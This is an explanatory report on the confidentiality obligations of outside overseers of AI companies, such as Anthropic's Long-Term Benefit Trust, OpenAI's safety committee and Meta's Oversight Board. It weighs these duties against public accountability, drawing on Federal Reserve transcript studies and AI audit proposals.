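# Confidentiality duties of outside overseers of AI companies and public accountability

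## Who oversees AI companies from outside, and what a duty of confidentiality is

Several AI companies have given people who are not employees a formal role in watching over safety and the public interest. Some of these outside overseers are trustees with power over who sits on the company's board, some are directors, and others are researchers or doctors whom the company consults. To be useful, they need to see material that the company keeps from the public, and in return the company usually asks them not to disclose it. This obligation is called a duty of confidentiality, and it can come from a contract, a code of conduct, a trust document or the law.

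The duty causes little trouble until the overseer and the company disagree. Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and one of its outside overseers reads an internal test in which the model gave a novice most of the steps for making a dangerous pathogen. The company adds a filter, judges the remaining risk acceptable, releases the model and leaves the test out of its public safety report. The overseer thinks the filter is weak and that someone outside the company ought to know, but she signed a confidentiality agreement when she took the post. Her options depend a good deal on which kind of post she holds.

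### Trustees, directors, advisers and a review board

A trustee holds powers over a company and must use them for the purpose written into a trust. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set up a trust of this kind in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It created a class of shares, Class T, for the trust alone. These shares earn their holder no money, but they carry the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, which gives the trust most of its power.

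Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts benefit particular people, but Delaware, the US state whose law governs this one, also permits trusts that serve a purpose. The LTBT has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. The trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money.

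The board has since grown to seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, in early October 2026 the trust had four seats, holders of common stock had two, and investors with preferred stock had one. One of the trust's seats was vacant, so the trust had chosen three of the six serving directors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

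Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones to one-year terms after consulting the company. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic and get no share of its profits, and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four members in late October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

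The trustees have no vote on whether to release a model. They advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, and Anthropic must notify them before it takes certain large steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Beyond that they have a broad right to ask. As Morley and colleagues explained, trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit. A right to ask works best for a trustee who already suspects that there is something to ask about. The overseer in the example might never have seen the pathogen test unless someone at the company had brought it up. (The trust agreement itself became public only in October 2026, among the exhibits to Anthropic's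 stock market filing that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through.)

A non-employee director is closer to the decisions, because she sits on the board and votes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee made up of such directors. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business. It could only make recommendations until September 2024, when the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that it then gained the power to supervise the safety evaluations of new models and to delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, which Fortune (2025) described as a panel of four with the authority to halt a release.

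The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped found the field of AI alignment, to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the board of the business. It did not announce what it pays him or what OpenAI has to tell the committee, though the committee cannot supervise an evaluation without seeing the results. Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, so he has held oversight roles at two direct competitors. This is common enough in a small field, and it gives both companies an interest in what information overseers take with them.

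Advisers have no such powers. They sit on a council that gives the company opinions it may ignore. OpenAI set one up in October 2025 to discuss how its products affect mental health, particularly among teenagers. OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI picked the members, and by June 2026 it listed six, mostly psychologists and researchers on technology and health. They have recurring meetings and regular check-ins with OpenAI's teams. The company decides what to bring to them, and it did not announce their pay or any right to information.

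The Oversight Board is a standing review body that rules on disputes over what people may post on the platforms of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It reviews content moderation rather than the safety of Meta's AI models, so it matters here chiefly as an example of an overseer that speaks in public. Meta funds the Board through an intermediary trust. The trust had six trustees in April 2025 and owns a separate company that employs the Board's staff, according to the Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed*. Meta helped select the first members, whom the trustees formally appointed and the trust pays. Meta has committed to carrying out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the Board's opinions on general policy are only advisory. Members work from the case material that Meta supplies and can put questions to the company.

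An earlier version of the Oversight Board's trust agreement, which the Board put online (Oversight Board, 2023), requires the Board to work in the open and give clear public reasons for its decisions without exposing private information about Meta's users. This limit protects the users' confidentiality rather than Meta's.

### The legal terms

The overseer in the example signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which someone promises not to reveal specified information. Many NDAs cover everything non-public that the signer learns in the role, which would clearly include the pathogen test. If she reveals the test, the company can sue her for its losses or ask a court to order her to stop.

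A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even using public information. If the overseer never mentions the test but writes in a newspaper that the company's published safety report is thin and that readers should not rely on it, she has kept her NDA but broken any non-disparagement clause she signed.

Some overseers must keep information confidential even if they have signed nothing, because they have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for another person, a company or a purpose. Directors owe this duty to their corporation. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both incorporated, it includes keeping the corporation's confidences. A member of an advisory council usually has no fiduciary duty, so her confidentiality obligations depend almost entirely on her contract.

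A trustee's duty of confidentiality is less clear, because a trustee of a purpose trust owes loyalty to the purpose. If that purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity, one trustee might conclude that she must warn people about the weak filter, while another might conclude that she must stay quiet because managers who expect leaks will stop showing trustees bad news.

In US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company's method of training a model clearly qualifies, and the details of how the filter works probably do too. It is less clear whether the bare fact that a model failed a safety test qualifies, although the company could argue that a rival would pay to know it. Trade secret law applies alongside any contract, so an overseer who never signed an NDA can still be taken to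 court for passing on a secret she received in confidence.

A carve-out is an exception to a confidentiality duty, either written into the contract or imposed by law. A protected disclosure is one for which the law shields the speaker from retaliation, liability or both. An overseer can easily have one without the other, though people tend to confuse them. Suppose our overseer is an adviser whose NDA has a carve-out for reports to regulators, and the local law forbids retaliation only against employees. She may report the test to a regulator without breaking her promise, but the company may then drop her from the council for doing so.

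### Four courses of action

Her simplest option is to raise the matter internally, which breaches no confidence as long as she speaks to people who are entitled to the information. The posts differ most clearly here. A trustee of the LTBT could ask Anthropic for the full results, press its leaders to publish them and, as a last resort, join the other trustees in replacing directors. A member of OpenAI's committee could argue for halting the release, and the committee could halt it if enough members voted to. An adviser can object at the next meeting.

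She could also tell an authority, meaning a public body with power to investigate or enforce the law. If the company sells shares and its statements to investors left out something important, the authority might be the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets. For other matters, it might be a state attorney general or a European regulator. The information leaves the company but doesn't necessarily reach the public.

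Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models, but he recuses himself there from all model evaluations and from everything to do with OpenAI.

An NDA most directly forbids telling the public, whether she gives an interview, writes an article or passes the test to a journalist. Going public is also the hardest step to reverse. If she describes the failure in enough detail to convince sceptics, she may tell would-be attackers where the filter is weak. A milder option is to address the public in a document that the company publishes, as the LTBT's trustees do in the commentary that closes Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026).

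Finally, she can resign. The public learns much more if she is allowed to explain why, since overseers also step down for reasons unrelated to a dispute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for example, left the LTBT in August 2026 to take a job at Anthropic. An overseer who resigns loses her access and any vote she had, but she normally remains bound by her confidentiality duty, because NDAs commonly outlast the post.

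An overseer can combine these courses, but the order matters. Going to the board first and to a regulator later shows that she gave the company a chance to respond, but it also warns the company that a report may be coming.

### Accountability to the company and to the public

Being accountable to someone means owing them an explanation and facing consequences if they find it inadequate. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), it explained that in an ordinary corporation only stockholders may elect, remove or sue directors. Customers, workers and suppliers lack these rights but can bargain over their terms with the company. The general public has no contract or bargaining power, but a large-scale harm from a product may still affect them. Economists call such harms to third parties externalities. Anthropic expected those of AI to be exceptionally large, and it created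 the trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of its directors.

This changes who can hold the directors to account, but it does not give the public that power. The public also has no direct power over the trustees. Morley and colleagues named those who may enforce the trust in court: the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

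The founders' position has also become stronger. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, they receive a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, though not on the directors whom the LTBT elects. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT.

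A confidentiality duty need not weaken an overseer's accountability to the company, but it does weaken her accountability to the public. She can speak frankly with the board about the filter, and the board can judge whether she is doing her job. People outside the company can't judge that, because they don't know there was a test, let alone whether she fought hard over the results and lost or ignored them.

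Public officials can act for the public to some extent. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, and in the United States state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before it went through in October 2025, and OpenAI made commitments about its governance as a result. An attorney general can demand documents that ordinary citizens can't obtain. But most of what a company hands over in such a review also stays confidential, so citizens have to trust the official's judgment instead of the overseer's.

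## What the confidentiality terms forbid

The overseer in the pathogen example may be free to tell someone about the test, depending on how the company's lawyers worded her duty of confidentiality. An NDA might let her go to a regulator and forbid her only to speak to the press, or it might forbid her even to mention that her committee had met.

### The parts of a confidentiality duty

An overseer often has several duties of confidentiality at once. A director owes a fiduciary duty before she signs anything, and the company may add a contract and a code of conduct. The company can often amend the code after she has joined, but normally neither party can change the contract alone. The fiduciary duty comes from the law and leaves more room for argument than a contract does. In a contract claim, the court asks whether the contract covered what she disclosed, while in a fiduciary claim it asks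 whether she acted loyally. She can therefore answer a fiduciary claim by arguing that her disclosure benefited the company, although the judge may not believe her.

Contracts also define what counts as confidential. A narrow definition covers trade secrets, or documents the company has marked as confidential. A broad one covers everything non-public she learns in the role, usually except what she already knew or lawfully got from someone else. If a newspaper published the pathogen test, she could probably discuss the article, but confirming that it was accurate would be riskier, since only an insider can do that. Some definitions cover discussions as well as facts. Under one of these, she might break her duty by telling a friend that the committee had split over the filter, even if she said nothing about the test.

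Some confidentiality duties end a few years after the overseer leaves, and others have no end date. Trade secret law protects information for as long as it remains secret. Even a two-year limit is long in this field, because by the time it expires, the company will probably have replaced the model the overseer wanted to warn people about.

The party that signed the confidentiality agreement with an overseer can normally enforce it, and that party need not be the company she oversees. If she signs with a trust or a subsidiary, the company may have no right to sue unless the agreement gives it one or she signs a second agreement with the company.

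The simplest sanction for an overseer who breaches confidentiality is removal from the post. The company can also sue for damages, but it has to prove the loss the disclosure caused, which is easier for a stolen training method than for an embarrassing test result. If the company learns of her plan in time, an injunction, a court order to stay silent, works better because anyone who ignores it is in contempt of court. Companies can also withhold fees, or go further, as OpenAI did until 2024 with exit agreements that put departing employees' vested equity at risk.

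She may also lose her indemnity, the company's promise to pay an overseer's legal costs and damages if someone sues her over her work. Without it, an academic or the head of a charity could owe her lawyers more than she earned from the post, even if she won.

### The rules for members of the Oversight Board

The fullest public example of confidentiality terms comes from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts and has no role in testing frontier models. Its rules are therefore poor evidence of what an AI developer asks of its overseers, but they show how a large technology company and its lawyers approached the same problem.

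The Oversight Board's (2023) charter forbids members to publicly disclose confidential or proprietary information about Meta or its users unless Meta and the Board have both agreed beforehand. Members must also follow the Board's bylaws of June 2025, which are subordinate to the charter and include a code of conduct. They also sign a service agreement with the Board's operating company, which employs the Board's staff.

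Under the bylaws, members treat their deliberations as confidential and make only joint statements about decisions. The code is broader and requires them to keep secret all information about cases and colleagues, how they deliberate, and "the operations of the board". That last phrase could cover a great deal. For example, a member who told a journalist that Meta had begun to answer the Board's questions late, or to answer fewer of them, would arguably break the code, even though neither fact would be a trade secret or reveal anything about a user. Article 9 also obliges members to honor whatever agreements they have signed, and Article 10 requires them to pass interview requests about their service to the Board's director, who applies its communications policies.

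The rules mainly restrict members who want to speak for themselves, and the Board as a body has much more freedom. It publishes its rulings, it has criticised Meta in public, and its annual report must cover how promptly Meta responds to its decisions. A member who disagrees with a ruling can have her view printed in it, but without her name, because the Board does not reveal who sat on a panel.

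Article 5 of the code bars Board members, staff and their immediate families from interacting with government officials about members' service on the Board or the cases they are reviewing. Officials include every employee of a national or state government, a political party or a public international organisation, as well as candidates for state or federal office. Immediate family includes in-laws, so a member's brother-in-law may not discuss her cases with a friend who works at a ministry, even though he has signed no agreement.

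The rule makes most sense as a defence against governments that want posts removed or restored. But it also applies when a member asks for the meeting, and it has no exception for regulators. If she saw in a case file that Meta had misled a European regulator, the wording would stop her from telling that regulator.

Article 11 appears at first to offer a way round this. Anyone who suspects a breach of the code must report it to the director at once, and must go to law enforcement if the breach may also involve a crime. The operating company promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. However, the article deals with breaches of the code, which binds members and staff but not Meta. A member who learns that a colleague took a bribe has to report it, and the promise protects her when she does. If she learns that Meta broke the law, she gets neither the instruction nor the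 promise. (She can face discipline for failing to report a colleague's breach, which would presumably include a leak.)

Article 13 narrows her options further, because a law overrides the code only where it "specifically and expressly mandates" different conduct. A subpoena would qualify, but many whistleblower laws would not, since they permit and protect reports of wrongdoing without requiring them.

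Even so, some US and European statutes override terms that stop people from going to the authorities. The charter may also help a member who makes a report. Its Article 7 rules out any reading of the governing documents that would put Meta or the Board in breach of the law, and the charter prevails over the code where they conflict. The member could argue that if the law forbids Meta to block a report, the code cannot block it either. But she would be making that argument after she had reported, at some risk to her seat.

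Members sign their service agreements with the operating company, so Meta might have no right to enforce them. Article 8 addresses this by letting the operating company require members to sign additional agreements with Meta itself, including confidentiality agreements, as a condition of staying on. A member who breaks one of these agreements also breaks the code. The charter, bylaws and code set no end date for the confidentiality duty and provide no right to damages or an injunction. Any such terms would probably be in the additional agreements.

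Under the code, the trustees can discipline a member, with penalties ranging from a warning to removal. They may remove her only for breaching the code, not for how she voted on a case. Her fellow members can recommend her removal by a two-thirds vote, and the director or anyone in the public can also request it. Her pay also depends partly on her conduct, because each quarter the staff certify that members have met their contractual duties and are eligible for payment.

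Meta has no vote on removing a member. The trustees can amend the code, but they need Meta's consent to change Article 5, so they could not let members talk to the regulators that supervise Meta without asking Meta first. Meta may not withhold its consent unreasonably. Two-thirds of the members could relax the rule that limits them to joint statements if the trustees approved, and Meta could not veto the change. The members could not lift the ban on disclosing Meta's confidential information this way, because it is in the charter, which cannot be amended without Meta's agreement.

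### The trustees behind the Oversight Board

The trustees, who look after the money that Meta gives to the Board, work under a different document, the Oversight Board's trust agreement (2019), last amended in December 2025. Section 9.2 allows a trustee to disclose information about the trust, the operating company and the people connected with them if she reasonably thinks it necessary for running the trust, or for complying with the law, a court order or a direction from a public body with authority over her. She must give Meta reasonable notice beforehand unless the law forbids it.

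A regulator with jurisdiction could therefore get answers from a trustee by ordering her to give them. The section does not clearly allow a trustee to approach the regulator unasked. She might claim that running the trust properly required it, but she would still have to warn Meta first, which would give Meta time to ask a court to stop her.

One clause of the agreement frees trustees from liability for providing information to anyone or for failing to provide it. More generally, a trustee is liable only if someone proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that she acted in bad faith or with reckless indifference to the trust's purpose. Unless this is proven, the trust covers her legal costs, and it can advance the money while the case is still running. On this wording, if Meta sued a trustee over a leak, its own contributions to the trust could pay for her defence.

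The more serious threat is losing the seat. It pays $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, and both sums have risen with inflation since 2019. A majority of the trustees can remove a colleague for any reason. Meta can also remove her if someone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement, in any country, accusing her of gross negligence or certain other serious wrongs, even if she has not been charged.

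Meta may also direct a trustee to resign, with or without cause, during the last six months of any term. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta has the same power at the start of every term after the first, for a period that the published text gives as "sixtwelve (612) months". This looks like a botched attempt to replace six with twelve. If twelve is right, Meta can dismiss a trustee during the first twelve months and the last six of each three-year term, which is half the term. If six still stands, it can do so during a third of the term. Either way, a trustee who wants to tell the public something Meta would dislike is safest doing so in the middle of a term.

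Meta cannot remove a Board member for talking to the press. The trustees discipline members and decide whether to remove them, but Meta can replace the trustees at certain times, and this power indirectly affects the members.

### What is known of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's terms

Outsiders could not analyse the LTBT's rules in this way for most of its existence, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, complained about this and added that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust. In early October 2026 the agreement was still private, and loops noted that the trust did not have to make public filings about it.

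Theo Francis of *The Wall Street Journal* raised the issue again on 22 October, while Anthropic was seeking investors for its stock market listing. The article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described an opaque trust that could fill the board and block important decisions under rules Anthropic had not disclosed.

Four days later Anthropic filed its S-1 and included the trust agreement, which Rijo lists as exhibit 99.1, so anyone can now look up what it requires of trustees. On the cover pages of the prospectus, Anthropic described the trustees as independent and financially disinterested and explained what their shares can do, but not what the trustees may disclose. A Reuters report on the filing, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also covered votes and board seats but not disclosure rules. Reuters reported, for example,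 that directors would still have to follow the provisions about Anthropic's public benefit purpose if the trust's shares passed to someone with no duty to that purpose.

The trustees' rights to receive information are better documented. Morley and colleagues traced the right to advance notice of major steps to Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, so the trustees have it as holders of the Class T shares.

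These accounts don't state that the trustees must keep what they learn confidential, but that is a fairly safe inference. Anthropic's right to hold back its customers' confidential information suggests that it expects trustees to receive other confidential material and keep it to themselves, and it would be strange for a company to grant such broad access with no conditions. But the accounts aren't enough to infer the details that would matter most to a trustee who had just read the pathogen test: whether she may go to a regulator without the company's consent, whether she has to give notice first, and whether the duty continues after she leaves. She could learn these only from the agreement and anything else she signed.

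Anthropic has less financial leverage over a trustee than over most people who know its secrets, because she owns no company shares that it could threaten to cancel. However, Anthropic has said that the trustees consult it when they choose new trustees. If they also consult it about renewing her one-year term, a reputation for talking might keep her from getting a second.

### Who can enforce a purpose trust

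In an ordinary trust, the people who benefit can sue a trustee who breaks the trust's terms. A charitable trust benefits the public, so a state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. A purpose trust like the LTBT has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to hold the trustees to its terms. The Oversight Board's trust is also a Delaware purpose trust, and its agreement refers to an "enforcer", a role allowed by the state's purpose trust statute.

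At the LTBT, this role belongs to the company and to stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Someone who bought a few shares on the first day of trading would meet neither requirement.

This gives trustees a strong reason to err on the side of silence. If a trustee reveals the pathogen test, Anthropic has an obvious motive to sue her. If she keeps quiet when the trust's purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, required her to warn people, she has also failed in her duty. But only the company that wanted the silence and stockholders whose shares the warning might have hurt could sue her for it. A large stockholder who worried about catastrophes, or about buying into a company that hides them, might still sue, but few seem likely to, not least because they would first have to find out about the test.

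Stockholders may also be able to change what the trustees must keep secret. A large enough majority could tighten or loosen the confidentiality terms, unless the agreement exempts those terms from the stockholders' power to amend the trust.

### Directors and advisers at Anthropic and OpenAI

As directors, the two members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee already have a fiduciary duty of confidentiality. KSL named them as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elected both. Rijo noted that the exhibits to the S-1 also include documents on indemnification and directors' pay.

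Delaware lets a corporation indemnify a director who acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was in the corporation's interests, or at least not against them. A director who leaked the results of a failed safety test would struggle to meet this standard at an ordinary company. She would have a somewhat better argument at a company whose charter commits it to the long-term benefit of humanity, but she could not safely rely on that argument.

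Her duty could even keep her from telling the trustees who elected her about the test. Delaware courts have generally allowed a director to share board information with a stockholder that appointed her as its representative. A director elected by the LTBT is less clearly its representative, since the trust exists to choose good directors and not to give them instructions, so the company might object to her sharing information with the trustees. The trustees could instead use their own right to request the test results, but they would need to know that the test existed, and the director may not be free to tell them.

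OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee and its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI without publishing confidentiality terms for either. The committee's members at least owe the OpenAI Foundation a fiduciary duty as its directors, and an attorney general could act against them if they neglected the Foundation's charitable mission.

Christiano's position is more complicated because he is a director of the Foundation but only an observer on the board of the business. Observers usually have no fiduciary duty to the company, so companies tend to have them sign a confidentiality agreement instead. Whether he may repeat something could well depend on which board's meeting he heard it in.

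Members of the Expert Council have only their own agreements to go by. A psychologist on the council might see worrying data about how teenagers use ChatGPT. Unless she or OpenAI publishes her agreement, nobody else can know whether she may describe the data to a regulator, or even to a colleague at her university.

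## Why companies ask overseers for confidentiality

Companies would probably ask their overseers for confidentiality even if they had nothing embarrassing to hide. Some of what an overseer sees could help an attacker or a competitor, and people may speak less openly to someone who might repeat what they say. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they don't all apply to the same information or audiences. For example, a reason that justifies keeping a pathogen test out of a newspaper may not justify keeping it from a regulator.

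### Access

AI companies largely decide what their outside overseers see, and they show more to overseers who will keep it confidential. If a manager expects a bad test result to reach the press within a week, she can leave it off the committee's agenda or describe it so vaguely that it alarms nobody. Overseers who made one result public would therefore lose sight of later ones.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examined outside reviews of whether an AI company follows its own published rules for managing severe risks. They warned that employees too might withhold or alter information, because they fear retaliation or breaching their own confidentiality agreements. A review could also create evidence that the company knew of a danger and did too little, which would help anyone who later sued it for negligence.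 But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, and they are presumably more willing to do so if they trust the reviewer to be discreet.

This reason covers nearly everything an overseer learns, which helps explain why companies write such broad NDAs. But deep access doesn't always require complete silence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that companies routinely open sensitive records to financial auditors under controlled terms. The auditors keep most of what they read confidential but still publish an opinion on the accounts. Listed companies accept this partly because the law requires an audit, whereas an AI company can dissolve an advisory council that embarrasses it.

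The need to preserve access is a weaker reason for overseers to stay silent towards regulators. If overseers could report only serious wrongdoing to regulators, managers who had done nothing seriously wrong would have less reason to hide routine results from overseers. They might still hide some, because they couldn't be sure what an overseer would consider serious.

### Findings that would help attackers

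The full record of the pathogen test would include the novice's questions, the model's answers and perhaps the wording that gets past the new filter. Publishing it would help the people the filter is meant to stop. Publishing details of a company's security systems could help a thief steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief could then run the model without the company's safeguards.

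Outsiders sometimes cause security breaches. Homewood and colleagues cited a count of 247 incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The count isn't limited to reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how often overseers leak or lose the information they see.

Revealing that a problem exists is usually much less dangerous than revealing its technical details. Suppose the overseer reveals only that the company released a model that had given a novice most of the steps for making a pathogen. An attacker couldn't make a pathogen from that information, but he would learn which model to try. That could matter while the model's filter is still weak, so the overseer might reasonably wait until the company has fixed it. Other facts carry almost no such risk. If the company promised to test every model for biological dangers before release and then skipped a test, the overseer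 could reveal that without helping an attacker much.

Overseers are therefore justified in withholding dangerous details from the public and from anyone who can't store them safely, but not from an authority with secure systems and qualified staff. The authority may need those details to check whether the overseer is right, and could then confirm publicly that the problem exists without revealing the method.

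### Trade secrets and market-sensitive information

A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trains its models. Homewood and colleagues also listed release schedules among the commercial information a reviewer might expose. The risk is greater when an overseer has served two competitors, as Christiano has.

Companies that want to keep their training methods from rivals have to keep them from the public too, because rivals can read whatever is published. They don't have to keep them from regulators, who receive trade secrets in confidence in many industries. The need to protect trade secrets is also a weak reason to hide a broken safety commitment. Learning that Anthropic or OpenAI had skipped a test wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. The company might still lose customers over the news, but they would leave because of its conduct, not because a rival had copied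 its ideas.

Market-sensitive information is information that would move a company's share price if investors knew it. If an overseer at a listed company tells a friend that a failed test will delay the next model, the friend can sell shares before other investors find out, and both may be breaking the law. This risk is a strong reason not to tell a few people privately. It is a weaker reason not to tell everyone at once, since nobody could then trade ahead of others, although the company would still object to an overseer choosing the timing. It is no reason to withhold the information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices this kind of trading.

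### Candour and the Federal Reserve's transcripts

Committee members may also argue more freely in private. A member can raise a half-formed worry about the filter, admit that she doesn't understand the test or change her mind without having to explain herself later. This is a reason to keep the members' discussions confidential, but it has little bearing on the test result.

The best evidence on candour comes from an accident at the US Federal Reserve. The seven governors and 12 regional bank presidents on its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, all speak at meetings, but only 12 of them vote at any one time. Staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, with Congress pressing the Fed to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts going back to the 1970s still existed.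 The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for new meetings. Its chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Researchers could therefore compare what the same people said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, coded members' statements from 1989 to 1997. In her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Some members evidently disagreed with Greenspan in the room and then voted with him.

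*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared meetings before and after the change over the same period. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan, even accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The pattern of votes did not change. The Fed had always published votes, so this is what we would expect if publishing the transcripts caused members to voice less disagreement.

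With a simple before-and-after comparison, researchers can still mistake the effects of other changes for the effect of publication. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to avoid this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* by comparing newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have shorter track records, so they have more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions of them, and publication should affect them more. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of changes that influenced everyone at a meeting equally, such as a recession.

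The researchers followed the 19 people who were members in late 1993 from 1989 to 1997. They used software to count the members' questions, statements and numbers and to sort their words into topics. They separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the policy discussion, in which they react to the chair's proposal. The table gives the changes as percentages of the average before publication. The newcomer columns show how much more a member's behaviour changed than a colleague's with 20 more years at the Fed.

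| Measure | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, policy discussion | Newcomers relative to veterans, economic discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | −29.4% | −52.1% | −3.3% (not significant) |
| Statements made | −15.7% | −33.7% | −6.4% (not significant) |
| Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% | +48.1% |

The column for all members is only descriptive, partly because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections. The newcomer columns are better evidence. In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and covered more topics than before, as if they had prepared harder. Hansen and colleagues called this the discipline effect. The conformity effect appeared in the policy discussion, where newcomers asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics, and had an estimated chance of voicing no dissent from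 Greenspan that rose by about three percentage points relative to veterans.

To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured whether colleagues later talked about the topics a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential on this measure, including with Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. They did not claim that interest rate decisions improved. The result on dissent is also rather fragile, because it was not statistically significant when they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent or when they sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40.

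*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to judge the quality of the advice directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair 29% of the time. Publication cut this by about 10 percentage points, and cut disagreement among bank presidents by less than half as much. Yet the paper estimates that publication made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy, though their advice improved in recessions and worsened in booms. Its explanation is that members who habitually favoured high or low rates restrained themselves to look competent. The estimate depends heavily on the paper's model of what members knew and wanted, since nobody can directly observe which policy was right.

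Some of the debate may have moved to private meetings. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, argued that members who want to look competent will settle their differences beforehand and then show agreement in the transcribed meeting. They found the FOMC's record broadly consistent with this. Calomiris (2020) made a similar point about votes, noting that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but that only four of those dissents came after 1993. Governors work in the same buildings and can easily meet in private. However, the main results of Hansen and colleagues grew stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan, so private meetings among governors probably don't explain how newcomers changed.

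### From the Fed to an AI company

These studies are most relevant to overseers who make decisions as a group, such as the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI published a transcript of every meeting, a new member might read the evaluations more closely but hesitate to challenge the chair about a release.

The studies are much less relevant to an overseer who wants to reveal a test result. The Fed published nearly every word under the speaker's name, but the overseer could report that a model failed without repeating what any colleague said about it. FOMC members could also rely on their staff's briefings no matter what they said in meetings. An AI company can stop briefing an overseer it distrusts, and the Fed's experience doesn't show how often that would happen.

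Private discussion can produce conformity as well. A Fed governor's full term lasts 14 years, but many overseers hold their seats far less securely. An overseer who can't speak in public has a reputation mainly with the company and her fellow overseers, some of whom may have a say in whether she stays. Publication would at least give her a reason to care what outsiders think of her work. A five-year delay would be of little use, though, because in 2026 the public would be reading discussions from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

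Hansen and colleagues drew a practical lesson from the Bank of England, whose rate-setters spent one day in open-ended debate and the next reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. A committee overseeing an AI company could similarly argue in private and then publish its conclusion with each member's reasons. Meta's Oversight Board does something close to this, though it doesn't name the members who dissent.

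### Trading access for secrecy in AI audits

Outside auditors can't verify much about an AI company without seeing confidential material, but they have to publish something to inform the public. Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors examine the inner workings of models, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. In return, auditors would accept strict limits on how they handle what they see. For the most sensitive material, a company might admit only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a restrictive NDA, or have an AI system summarise documents that the company could not safely share.

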